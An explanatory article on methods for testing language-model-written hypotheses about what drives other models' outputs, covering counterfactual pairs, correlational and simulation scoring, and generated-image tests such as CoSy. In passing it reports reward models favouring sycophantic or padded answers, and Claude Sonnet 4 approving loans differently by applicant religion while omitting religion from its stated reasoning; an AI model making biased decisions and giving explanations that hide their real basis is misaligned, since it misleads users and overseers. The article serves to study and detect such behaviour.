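# Testing LLM-written hypotheses about model behaviour with generated counterfactual inputs

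## What does it take to test a written claim about a model?

A neural network computes its output using millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell by reading the weights which feature of an image or text decided the result. Researchers have begun to use language models to answer this question. Given data about another model, a language model writes an ordinary sentence about it, such as "this pedestrian detector relies on crosswalks". Such claims are easy to produce and understand, but they can easily be false. To test one, researchers generate images or texts with the named feature and others without it, run the model it describes on both sets, and check whether the output changes as the claim predicts.

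The written claim is the hypothesis, and the model it describes is the target model. A target can be a whole system, such as an image classifier or chatbot, or part of one, such as a single neuron. The response is whatever the researchers measure at the target's output, such as a class score, a neuron's activation, a reward, or how often a behaviour occurs.

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) reported the crosswalk claim about YOLOv8, an object detector trained for autonomous driving, in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. They test such a claim by having a language model write ten descriptions of scenes that should score high if the hypothesis is right and ten that should score low. Here, the first ten describe pedestrians at crosswalks and the other ten describe pedestrians with no crosswalk. An image generator turns each description into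 a picture, and the detector scores all twenty. Every picture contains a pedestrian, so a detector that responded only to people should score the two sets about equally. If the average score is clearly higher for the crosswalk pictures, the hypothesis passes this test.

### Where the hypotheses come from

The language model needs evidence on which to base its hypothesis. For a neuron or a class score, the obvious evidence is the existing images that give it the highest value, and the language model describes what those images share. Li and colleagues used this kind of method as a baseline, modelled on MILAN, an earlier system that runs no experiments of its own.

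Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement, require slightly different material. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, sampled answers to the same prompts from several open language models and had a reward model score them. They then showed the answers and scores to another language model and asked which features were more common in the high-scoring answers. They did not tell this language model that they were looking for reward model biases, because they did not want it to repeat biases described in its training data.

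A hypothesis can also start from changes known to matter in single cases. *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to an image classifier. An algorithm first looks for small, meaningful changes to an image that flip the classifier's decision, and a second model describes each change in words. A language model then reads these captions, together with the decisions before and after each change, and looks for a rule that covers them. A single caption would fit several rules. If a red metal ball became brown and the decision flipped, the classifier might be tracking red objects, red metal objects, brown objects or brown metal ones.

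One approach gives the language model no information about the target's behaviour. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) studied how seven language models decide on job candidates, loan applications and university admissions. The model that wrote the hypotheses saw 30 of the inputs for each task and none of the decisions, and it proposed attributes that could plausibly sway a decision. The researchers then tested each proposal on between 766 and 2,500 inputs. Withholding the decisions prevents the model from fitting its hypotheses to accidents in the target's responses, but it also limits them to what a language model finds plausible. Wang and colleagues found that a leading reward model often preferred answers with extra spaces between the words, which hardly anyone would guess in advance. Their search began to explore this pattern because one of the sampled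 answers happened to contain a typing error.

Sometimes the hypothesis comes from the target model's own explanation of its answer. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) gives the example of a vision-language model that dated a street photograph to the 1950s and listed the cars as the most important visual clue. The test replaces the cars with rounded ones from the late 1990s and repeats the question. If the answer stays the same, the cars were probably less decisive than the model's explanation indicated.

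None of these origins is evidence that a hypothesis is true. Zablocki and colleagues say that the image changes their own method starts from are faithful to the classifier, because they flipped its decisions, but that the captioning model and the language model may both add noise or invent things when turning those changes into a general rule.

### Four parts of a test

A test needs a claim, inputs made from the claim, a measured response, and a rule that turns the responses into a verdict.

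The claim has to be specific enough for someone to make inputs with and without the feature it describes. "The model is biased about gender" is too broad because it leaves open what to change in the input. Arcuschin and colleagues have a language model write two instructions for each proposed concept, one for making it more prominent in an input and one for removing it. Their hiring task produced several versions of the gender concept. One swapped pronouns, another changed first names ("Neil" to "Neila"), and another added explicit markers such as "male Director". The researchers reported these versions separately because they may capture different aspects of the bias. That seems right, since a model could react to a pronoun line at the top of a résumé and ignore the first name. The broad claim would then be true or false depending on how the instruction was written.

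A tester can generate inputs from descriptions, as in the crosswalk test, or edit existing images or texts. The choice affects what the comparison can show. Two sets of generated pictures differ in many ways, including the people, the weather and the camera angle. Li and colleagues want this variety. Within each set, their descriptions hold the named attribute constant and let everything else vary, so a difference between the two sets' averages should reflect the attribute. This works only if the other differences are unrelated to the attribute, and with ten pictures in each set, those differences have little chance to cancel out.

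Editing one thing in an input produces a counterfactual pair, meaning two inputs that should differ only in the feature the hypothesis names. In one pair from the loan task, the applications contain the same financial details and differ by a single sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other, and it never mentioned religion in its reasoning.

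Both methods are interventions. The experimenter decides which inputs have the feature and measures how the response changes as a result. An intervention can add a feature or remove it, and it is worth trying both. Zablocki and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises images containing a red metal object, and test the hypothesis that it detects red objects. Removing the red objects changes the classifier's decision, which seems to confirm the hypothesis. But adding red objects that are not made of metal has no effect, so the hypothesis is only partly right. A test that only removed objects would have missed that the object must also be metal.

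For a counterfactual pair the arithmetic is short. Let *f* be the target model, *x* the original input and *x̃* the edited one. The effect on this input is *f*(*x̃*) − *f*(*x*). The average of such differences over many inputs estimates the causal concept effect (CaCE), the average change in the response when a concept is added or removed. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, define it for a concept *T* that changes from the value *t* to the value *t′*:

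$$\mathrm{CaCE}_f(T,t,t') = \mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid do(T=t')] - \mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid do(T=t)]$$

Here 𝔼 is an average over inputs, and *do*(*T* = *t′*) means that someone has set the concept *T* to the value *t′*. Selecting inputs that already have that value would give a different quantity, because those inputs may also have other things in common.

A test also needs a rule for deciding whether the claim passes, and published tests use different rules. Li and colleagues require the average scores of the two sets to differ by more than a threshold they set by experience. Wang and colleagues require that the reward model on average prefer the answers with the feature, and that a judge, in this case another language model that compares the two answers, on average prefer the answers without it. Both preferences must pass a significance test that gets stricter as the number of hypotheses grows. They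 include the judge because they are looking for undesirable preferences, and a reward model should prefer correct answers. Arcuschin and colleagues count the pairs in which the decision flips and check whether the flips go significantly more often in one direction. They also require that the model cite the feature as a reason in no more than 30% of those cases, since they want to find biases that its stated reasoning leaves out.

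In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) test claims that a particular edit to a prompt changes a language model's behaviour. They count a claim as true if the edit makes the behaviour at least 50 percentage points more or less frequent, and as false if the frequency changes by 15 points or less. They count it as neither if the change falls in between.

These rules give "relies on" different meanings. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than others, a highly significant difference across 2,500 applications. Under the rule of Karvonen and colleagues, a shift of the same size in the answers to a single prompt would make the claim false. Neither rule is wrong, but readers learn little from hearing that a hypothesis was "confirmed" unless they know which rule was used.

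### Why both versions can be observed

Questions of this kind are harder to answer in medicine. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a clinician who wants to know how a patient's disease would have developed with a certain drug. The patient either took the drug or did not, so the clinician can observe only one of the two outcomes. In 1986, the statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A randomised trial compares the average outcomes of two groups, but it cannot show both outcomes for any one patient.

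A model is much easier to test than a patient. Researchers can run the model on an input, change the input, and run it again with the same weights, and the first run doesn't affect the second. A classifier or a reward model ordinarily gives the same output for the same input, so one run on each version is enough to show how the output differs.

Feder and colleagues describe a classifier that predicts a diagnosis from a doctor's notes. The notes come from several hospitals, each with its own writing habits, and researchers suspect that the classifier responds to those habits. They would like to know what it would predict if another hospital had written up the same patient. Computing that prediction would be trivial with the second note, but nobody wrote it. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) explains that although neural networks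 are "fully observed, deterministic systems", the fundamental problem of causal inference still arises, because nobody observes the true counterfactual input. Someone has to make one, and the result is an approximation. For photographs, Zablocki and colleagues note that the ideal would be to alter the physical scene before the camera recorded it. Editing the image is the practical substitute, and it works only if the edit leaves the other concepts in the picture mostly unchanged.

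The two inputs in a pair may differ in more than the attribute being tested. Any other difference is an off-target change, and it could be what changed the response. Wang and colleagues warn that changing one attribute of an answer may bring along several correlated changes whose effects are hard to separate. A confounded generation is an input with an off-target change that could itself explain the response.

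Better editors should help a lot, but part of the difficulty is deciding what it means to change "only" one feature. Feder and colleagues consider rewriting a text from American into British English. "Colors" should become "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether the question is about spelling or about everything that comes with writing in another country. The crosswalk example has the same problem, since a crosswalk needs a road. If the pictures without crosswalks show people in parks, the test compares roads with parks as much as it tests the effect of crosswalks. A person on a road without a crosswalk is probably a better comparison, but someone has to decide that before the generator starts.

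Gat and colleagues try to make such decisions explicit. They first write down which concepts they believe influence which others. They then tell the rewriter which concept to change and which confounding concepts to hold fixed. They can also list concepts that may shift as a result. The assumptions may still be wrong, but other people can see them and object.

### When the model samples its answers

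A chatbot usually picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Running the original and edited prompts once each therefore proves little, because the answer might have changed without the edit. The test has to run each prompt repeatedly and measure how often the behaviour occurs.

Karvonen and colleagues sample 30 answers to each prompt. In one of their cases, the target model Gemma-3-27B had to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum, whose two parameters were misleadingly named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made this mistake in 1 of 30. This is a very clean counterfactual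 pair because renaming a parameter does not change what the program computes.

Arcuschin and colleagues instead take one answer for each version of an input and rely on having hundreds or thousands of inputs. Random flips should then go in each direction about equally often, and a real preference appears as an imbalance. An imbalance supports a claim about the model's decisions in general, but it is much weaker evidence about any single application. The pair in which one sentence about religion seems to make the model refuse the loan could, on its own, be due to chance.

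More runs do not help with every kind of instability. Karvonen and colleagues found that small changes to a prompt could switch the name of a story's main character from "Sarah" to "Anna" for no apparent reason. Thirty samples per version can establish that such a shift is real, but not why it happens. The researchers use language-model judges to filter cases like this out of their evaluation data.

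## Why is a good fit to existing data not enough?

Researchers usually have a set of inputs and the target model's responses to them, so they can check a hypothesis by measuring how well it matches those responses. This method, called correlational scoring, takes less work than making new inputs because it requires no image generator or rewriter, but a false hypothesis can score very well on it.

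### The boat and the water

Suppose a classifier labels a photo "boat" exactly when a hull is visible. Someone runs it on 200 photos, half of which show water:

| | Hull visible (label "boat") | No hull (label "no boat") |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 90 | 10 |
| No water | 10 | 90 |

Given a classifier's decisions on 200 photos, a language model generates the hypothesis that the classifier relies on water. This hypothesis predicts "boat" for every photo with water and "no boat" for the rest, so it matches 90 + 90 = 180 of the 200 decisions. The correlation between water and the label is 0.8. But the hypothesis is false, since all 200 labels stay the same if an editor adds water to the dry photos or removes it from the others and changes nothing else.

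The classifier's "boat" rate is 0.9 among photos with water and 0.1 among photos without it, a gap of 0.8. But the causal concept effect of water, which is the change in that rate when water is set to present rather than absent, is 0. The whole gap comes from the hulls, which are nine times as common in the photos with water.

Twenty photos in the data are evidence against the hypothesis. Ten show water without a hull, ten show a hull on dry land, and "water" gives the wrong answer for all of them. But someone who scored the hypothesis on ten randomly chosen photos would see none of these twenty about a third of the time. If the collection had no such photos, "water" and "hull" would fit it equally well, and scoring more photos of the same kind could not show which is right.

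If the language model had also proposed "hull", that hypothesis would have matched all 200 decisions and beaten "water". So correlational scoring can find the right hypothesis if someone has proposed it and the data include cases where its predictions differ from those of the other hypotheses. "Water" also predicts the classifier's labels fairly well on similar photos. But it would be wrong about every photo from a boatyard where all the photos show a hull and none shows water.

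### Simulation scoring

The best-known correlational score was designed for neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller language model. GPT-4 first received pieces of text that activated a neuron and wrote a short description of what they had in common. It then received only the description and some text, and predicted how strongly the neuron would respond to each token, meaning each word or word fragment. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the neuron's true activations:

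$$r=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(\hat a_i-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat a_i-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Here *aᵢ* is the true activation on token *i*, *âᵢ* is the predicted one, and the bars mark averages over all tokens. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions unrelated to the true activations score about 0. Doubling every prediction leaves the score unchanged, so GPT-4 only has to predict the relative sizes of the activations.

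OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8. OpenAI warned that even these high-scoring explanations might fail on unusual texts, because they were "simply describing a correlation".

### Detection and fuzzing

Much of this work has since moved from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that represents the activations of a model's layer as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a single concept. One model can have millions of features, so simulation scoring takes a lot of compute.

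Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced the predicted strengths with yes-or-no questions. In detection, a language model reads the description and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in each of several short texts. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the language model decides whether they fit the description. Using Llama 70B to score 100,000 features on 100 texts each would cost about $590 for detection and $680 for fuzzing. Simulation would cost $3,600 in its cheapest form, and $18,700 if the model predicts one token at a time. The cheaper methods seem to lose little quality. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

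Both of the scores that need less compute include texts on which the feature is inactive, which helps catch descriptions that are too broad. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" covers every activation, so it has high recall, but it also predicts many activations that never happen, so it has low precision. The description "stop after don't" has high precision but low recall, because it misses the activations after "won't". According to EleutherAI, simulation scoring is biased toward recall, so it scores the broad description too highly.

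In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) report that most evaluations of SAE interpretability have one language model write an explanation and another score how well the explanation predicts activations. For example, *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) uses detection with Paulo and colleagues' delphi library and an existing collection of texts. It contrasts this with generation scoring, which creates new texts for the evaluation.

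### What a score can owe to the choice of examples

A correlational score depends on which existing inputs the tester picks. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a hypothetical feature that activates on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of text would probably contain neither, so the scorer would have no activations to check a description against.

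Testers therefore add texts that they know activate the feature, but the way these texts are selected can reveal the right answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, a public site that stores explanations of SAE features and their scores. The activating examples were 17-token snippets cut around the point of strongest activation, so that point was on the middle token in 91.3% of cases. Chen tested the rule "answer yes if the middle token is marked", which ignores the explanation. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating examples, was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for language models that had read the explanations.

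Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the code. If the marks on the non-activating examples were placed at random, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead would no longer be statistically clear. But a rule that only counts the marks, and so does not depend on their positions, scored 0.969. Chen found a similar problem in OpenAI's data for GPT-2 XL, where each neuron's five most strongly activating texts come first in the file. Predicting activity only on those five texts scored 0.227 on average over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

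Chen did not show that the language models used these shortcuts, or that the shortcuts changed which features scored best. But the shortcuts do make the size of a score hard to interpret without a baseline. One good baseline is the score after shuffling the explanations among the features. On text cut at random positions, one scoring model reached 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so it must have been using the content of the explanations. However, this check cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies it, since "water" would easily beat a shuffled hypothesis about the boat classifier.

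Scores also vary from one sample of texts to another. When van der Ben and colleagues drew new activating examples from the same collection, the ten features with the best simulation or detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict. The average score over all features hardly changed, so a researcher who looked only at averages would miss the change in the top ten.

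### How accurate were GPT-4's best explanations?

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) evaluates 300 of the GPT-2 XL neuron explanations that had scored at least 0.8. Its "observational mode" treats each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on all the strings the explanation describes and on no others.

To test whether the neuron activated on all text that fit the explanation, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit and put each into a sentence. To test whether it activated on no other text, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fit the explanation. The researchers checked the resulting sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid and removed the rest.

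On average, the neurons activated on only 64% of the strings their explanations covered (precision). The explanations covered only 50% of the strings that activated the neurons (recall). GPT-4 had described one neuron as responding to reflexive pronouns. The neuron activated on "themselves" in one sentence but not on "herself" in another. It also activated in a sentence about someone twisting a doorknob.

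The mean F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons scored 0, so GPT-4's explanations contained real information. But among the 300 explanations, which all had original simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, a higher simulation score did not indicate greater accuracy. The correlation between F1 and simulation score was −0.1, though the narrow range of simulation scores may partly explain this.

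Huang and colleagues show how a wrong explanation can score well, using the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" and the explanation "years 2000 and 2001". The explanation is wrong about "2001", which is half of what it covers. The simulation score used ten texts, five with the strongest activations and five drawn at random. The first five all contain "2000", so the error shows up only if one of the random five contains "2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is about 0.5%, and the explanation will nearly always get a perfect score. Testing the neuron on sentences generated to contain "2001" exposes the error at once.

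The observational mode already goes beyond existing data, because GPT-3.5 writes some of the sentences to test the explanation. The researchers record the neuron's activations without changing them. Adding a matching version of each sentence without the named word would create counterfactual pairs.

### Changing the input or changing the activation

Huang and colleagues also have an intervention mode, but it changes the neuron's activation, not the input. Take the prompt "The year after 2023 is", which the model should complete with 2024. The researchers run the model on "The year after 2000 is", record the neuron's activation, and then rerun the 2023 prompt with that value in place of the neuron's own. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses for its answer, the answer should change to 2001. If it stays 2024, the neuron does not control the answer in this task.

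Huang and colleagues applied this swap to groups of neurons on tasks about numbers, verbs, times and places. Swapping neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations changed the answers about as often as swapping neurons chosen at random, except on numbers. They never found a task in which swapping one neuron was enough to change the model's behaviour, so they suggest that some of the failure may come from trying to explain single neurons.

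An input intervention tests what makes the neuron activate, while an activation intervention tests what the neuron's activity does to the model's output. The results can differ. Suppose a neuron activates only on years. Replacing "2000" with "pizza" in the prompt stops it from activating, so the hypothesis that it responds to years is correct. But if the later layers don't use this neuron, overwriting its activation changes nothing, and the claim that the model uses it to work with years is false.

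The opposite also occurs. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that causes the model to produce words associated with reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description. They also scored many features both by fuzzing and by how well a description matched the text the model wrote when they intervened on the feature. The two scores had a slight negative correlation. A researcher who used only fuzzing would have dismissed some features whose effects are easy to describe.

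Recent work tests separately whether a description predicts which inputs activate a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), a language model uses a feature's description to write some texts that should activate the feature and some that should not, and the researchers compare the average activations. To test the description of the output, they hold the feature at a high value while the studied model generates text, then evaluate the description against that text. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses the same two scores, and *From Input to Output* (2026) gives each feature separate hypotheses about its inputs and its effects.

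The response of an entire image classifier or reward model is its final output, so there are no later layers for it to influence. A claim that a detector relies on crosswalks is about the input, so the test should change the input.

### The same correlation on natural and controlled text

In tests of reward models, the source of the inputs can matter more than the choice of statistic. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether four reward models and three language models acting as judges overvalue five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They argue that simple correlations were not enough because these can mix the effects of different features. A longer answer may also contain more lists, for instance.

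The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite answers to strengthen one feature at a time, then rewrite them again to correct for changes that rewriting introduces. They collected 100 pairs per feature and had three people judge each pair. The reward models preferred the answer with more of the feature in over 60% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in about 40%. They chose the answer with list formatting in 89.5% of pairs, but people mostly liked lists too, so the models disagreed with them in only about 15% of those pairs, compared with over 50% for jargon and vagueness. A test can show that a model relies on a feature without showing that this reliance is a mistake.

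Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that the features had a mean correlation of −0.12 with human preference labels and +0.36 with the labels of a strong reward model. Both figures come from the rewritten pairs, in which GPT-4o had changed mainly one feature. The other features therefore had little chance to produce the correlation, which makes these figures much better evidence about causes than the same figures from natural text would be. A different formula would not have fixed the boat example, because the problem was that water and hulls occurred together in the photos.

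The researchers took 2,500 natural pairs of answers from the reward models' training set. When only one answer in a pair had a structured format, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. In the controlled pairs, the human preference for structure was substantially stronger and the preference for jargon was weaker, while the correlations for the other three features hardly changed. The researchers suggest that people may notice a feature more when it is isolated, whereas in natural answers it often comes with other differences. They calculated the reward models' own correlations only on the controlled pairs, so the comparison shows how natural data can mislead about people's preferences, but not how large the error is for reward models.

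### Correlation as a first filter

Correlational scoring is still useful because it is cheap enough to apply to every hypothesis on a long list, while intervention tests need new inputs for each one. The cheapest version described by Paulo and colleagues uses a small embedding model to measure the similarity between the description and each text. It costs about $50 per 100,000 features, but its rank correlation with human ratings was only 0.32.

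Correlational scoring also uses natural inputs. An unedited photo of a harbour has no artefacts from removing a boat, and it resembles the pictures the classifier will process in use. Correlation can even help identify causes. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the neurons whose activations best tracked the words for a concept had far more effect on the model's answers than those chosen using GPT-4's explanations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the words accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

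It therefore makes sense to score hypotheses on existing data first and generate inputs only for those that survive, as GIFT does with a correlational filter. The filter should be lenient, though, because it can reject true hypotheses. If every photo in a collection showed a hull, the presence of a hull could not correlate with anything, even if it decided every label. Rare features have the same problem. Ordinary answers almost never have extra spaces between the words, so they would have given a filter almost no evidence for the bias that Wang and colleagues found. If a feature hardly varies in the existing data, testers should skip the filter and generate inputs with and without the feature.

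## How are newly generated images used to test a claim?

Researchers can test a claim about an image classifier on new images made by a text-to-image model. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) did this early on, in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, to find mistakes made by a ResNet-50 (a standard classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection) and describe them in words. Their search included most of the steps used in later tests.

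### Flies on flowers

The researchers started with a plain prompt, "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and used the image generator Imagen to make a very large number of pictures from it. The classifier labelled 0.0014% of them "bee". A second model, Flamingo, then wrote captions for misclassified pictures. One caption described the fly on a yellow flower, in focus, against a blurred green background.

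Each caption served as a hypothesis about the cause of the mistake. To test it, the researchers generated new pictures from the caption and checked whether the classifier *f* failed more often on them than on pictures from the plain prompt. With *y* for the true label and *z* for the caption, the hypothesis passes if

$$P(f(x)\neq y \mid z, y) > P(f(x)\neq y \mid y)$$

They then shortened the caption by trying each of its sentences alone and dropping adjectives. The sentence "It is on a flower" alone raised the rate of "bee" labels to 0.72%, about 500 times the baseline. Putting a crayfish in a net raised the rate of "chainlink fence" labels from 0.00047% to 1.73%.

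The researchers generated pictures for each prompt until 20 had the mistake. This took about 1.4 million pictures for the plain fly prompt and 2,800 for flies on flowers. Twenty mistakes give only a rough estimate of each rate, but chance cannot explain a 500-fold difference.

The effect could still have come from a peculiarity of Imagen's pictures, so Wiles and colleagues repeated the comparison with another generator, DALL·E 2, using 30 pictures per prompt. Adding the flower raised the number of flies labelled "bee" from zero to nine. They also collected 30 photographs per query from Google Image Search. In these, the flower raised the number from zero to two, and the net raised the number of "chainlink fence" labels from zero to four. The counts from photographs are small, but they don't depend on an image generator.

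A hypothesis can pass such a test even when a better one exists. For Persian cats, the search found that "the background is green" raised the rate at which images were mistakenly labelled "snow leopard" from 0.00022% to 0.0032%. No caption had suggested snow, but when the researchers tried a sentence of their own, with the cat walking in snow, the rate rose to 0.016%, five times the rate with a green background.

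### From a description to a set of pictures

In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) turn this approach into a general test for descriptions of single neurons in image models. They generate 50 pictures from a description, run the model on them, and compare the neuron's activations with those on a control set of ordinary photographs.

Kopf and colleagues turn the description into a prompt by inserting it into a fixed template. The 50 pictures differ because the generator starts from different random noise each time. They compared several templates by measuring how closely the results resembled real photographs. "Realistic photo of a close up of", followed by the description, worked best for objects, while "photo of" worked better for scenes.

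With a fixed template, what varies between pictures depends on the image generator, which may produce much the same scene 50 times. A language model can instead write a different prompt for each picture. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke et al., 2026) uses 15 prompts per hypothesis and makes one picture from each. The prompts keep the features named in the hypothesis and vary those that should not matter if it is true. For a neuron that supposedly responds to dark, rounded objects with bright highlights on a pale background, the prompts would vary the object and material but keep the shape, highlight and background. A hypothesis that holds for only one kind of object is more likely to fail on these varied pictures.

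The choice of control images also affects the result. Wiles and colleagues compared flies on flowers with flies in general, so the main difference was the flower. Kopf and colleagues use a balanced selection of the photographs that developers would normally use to check the model's accuracy. For an ImageNet model, these include animals, vehicles, tools and many other things. Their comparison therefore shows whether the neuron responds more to the described concept than to pictures in general.

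### Two ways to score the difference

Let *A*₀ be the neuron's activations on the *n* control images and *A*₁ its activations on the *m* generated ones. The first score in CoSy is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which compares every generated image with every control image:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{a\in A_0}\sum_{b\in A_1}\mathbf{1}[a<b]$$

The term **1**[*a* < *b*] is 1 if the generated image activates the neuron more strongly than the control image, and 0 otherwise. The AUC is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen generated image activates the neuron more strongly than a randomly chosen control image. A useless description scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

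The second score is the mean activation difference (MAD). It subtracts the control average from the average for the generated images and divides the result by the standard deviation of the control activations, *s*₀:

$$\mathrm{MAD}=\frac{\bar b-\bar a}{s_0}$$

Suppose a neuron's activations on five control images are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.58. Two descriptions each get three generated images:

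| | Activations on generated images | Mean | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description A | 4.5, 6, 7.5 | 6 | 14/15 = 0.93 | 1.90 |
| Description B | 1.5, 1.5, 15 | 6 | 7/15 = 0.47 | 1.90 |

The MAD is the same for both descriptions, but a single image produces the whole effect for description B. The AUC shows this because it measures how often the generated images activate the neuron more than the comparison images do, and ignores by how much. It can therefore miss large differences in strength. If the activations for description A were 45, 60 and 75, the neuron would be responding ten times as strongly, but the AUC would rise only to 1. It makes sense to report both measures.

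Kopf and colleagues checked the scores on neurons whose correct description is obvious. Each neuron in a classifier's output layer stands for one class, such as "coffee mug", so the class name should score well. Across four ImageNet models, the correct names had average AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99, while randomly chosen names scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

The low scores for random names also suggest that comparing synthetic test images with control photographs did not inflate the results. If a neuron had responded to traces of image generation, any description would have seemed correct, and random ones would have scored well above 0.5. But most random names are easy to reject, so this check does little to show whether CoSy could distinguish "coffee mug" from "cup".

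### Which descriptions passed

Kopf and colleagues then used CoSy to compare three methods for describing neurons. MILAN writes free text, CLIP-Dissect chooses from a list of common English words and class names, and INVERT chooses from the labels of a dataset. None of them asks a modern language model for a hypothesis, but CoSy needs only the text and would treat such a hypothesis in the same way. The researchers tested 50 random neurons near the output of each of six models. These are the average AUCs for four of them:

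| Target model | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, trained on ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-50, trained on Places365 (scenes) | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

INVERT has an advantage when methods are scored by AUC, because it picks the label with the highest AUC on existing photographs. By MAD, CLIP-Dissect came out ahead on all four convolutional networks in the study. Which of two good methods ranks higher can therefore depend on the score, but MILAN did poorly on both.

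MILAN's descriptions included "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing". It is hard to generate images from "nothing", so a low score may mean that the description is wrong about the neuron or only that it is hard to draw. Kopf and colleagues reply that an explanation should be understandable to people anyway. That is a fair criticism of "similar patterns", but less so of "white areas", which could be exactly right for a neuron that responds to a simple visual pattern. In ResNet-18, all the methods tended to score lower in the layers closer to the input, where such neurons are common. It's unclear how much of this decline is due to worse descriptions and how much to the test.

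### Discarding hypotheses that fail

An AUC of 0.9 does not mean that the neuron responds strongly to the generated images. It could come from a set of images that all rank just above 90% of the controls. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, set a higher bar. They find the activation *T* that only 1% of existing images exceed, and calculate the share of generated images that exceed it:

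$$\mathrm{AR}=\frac{\text{number of generated images with activation}>T}{\text{number of generated images}}$$

This is called the activation rate. If generated images behave like photographs, a description unrelated to the neuron should have a rate of about 1%.

The method first selects neurons whose strongest responses are much stronger than their typical ones. It collects the 20 images that activate each neuron most, crops them to the relevant region and groups similar crops together. CLIP, a model that measures how well texts match images, then picks two concepts for each group from a fixed list. A neuron can therefore have several hypotheses, and the method generates separate images for each.

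For one neuron in ResNet-18, the hypotheses included "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". The activation rate was 0.98 for generated images of the coat and 0.26 for those of the beards, and Ji and colleagues concluded that the beard hypothesis may be wrong. But 0.26 is about 26 times the rate for unrelated photographs, possibly because many of the generated animals with beards also had curly coats. The lower rate is a good reason to prefer the coat hypothesis, but it doesn't rule out that beards help activate the neuron.

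Ji and colleagues calculate the mean activation rate over all hypotheses, drop those below it, and calculate the mean again over the rest. If four hypotheses have rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6, so the last two are dropped and the new mean is 0.85. This raises the mean without improving the remaining descriptions. Because the cutoff depends on the batch, a hypothesis with a rate of 0.5 would be dropped here but kept in a batch with a mean below 0.5.

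On a ResNet-50, the full method reached a mean activation rate of 86.29%, compared with 57.91% for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the older methods. Ji and colleagues summarise this as roughly 1.5 times the previous best. Without the verification step, their hypotheses averaged 72.87%. That is probably the fairer figure to compare, because the older methods' averages seem to include their weak hypotheses, and it lowers the ratio to about 1.26. Some of the remaining lead may come from leaving out neurons without a clear preference, which are harder to describe.

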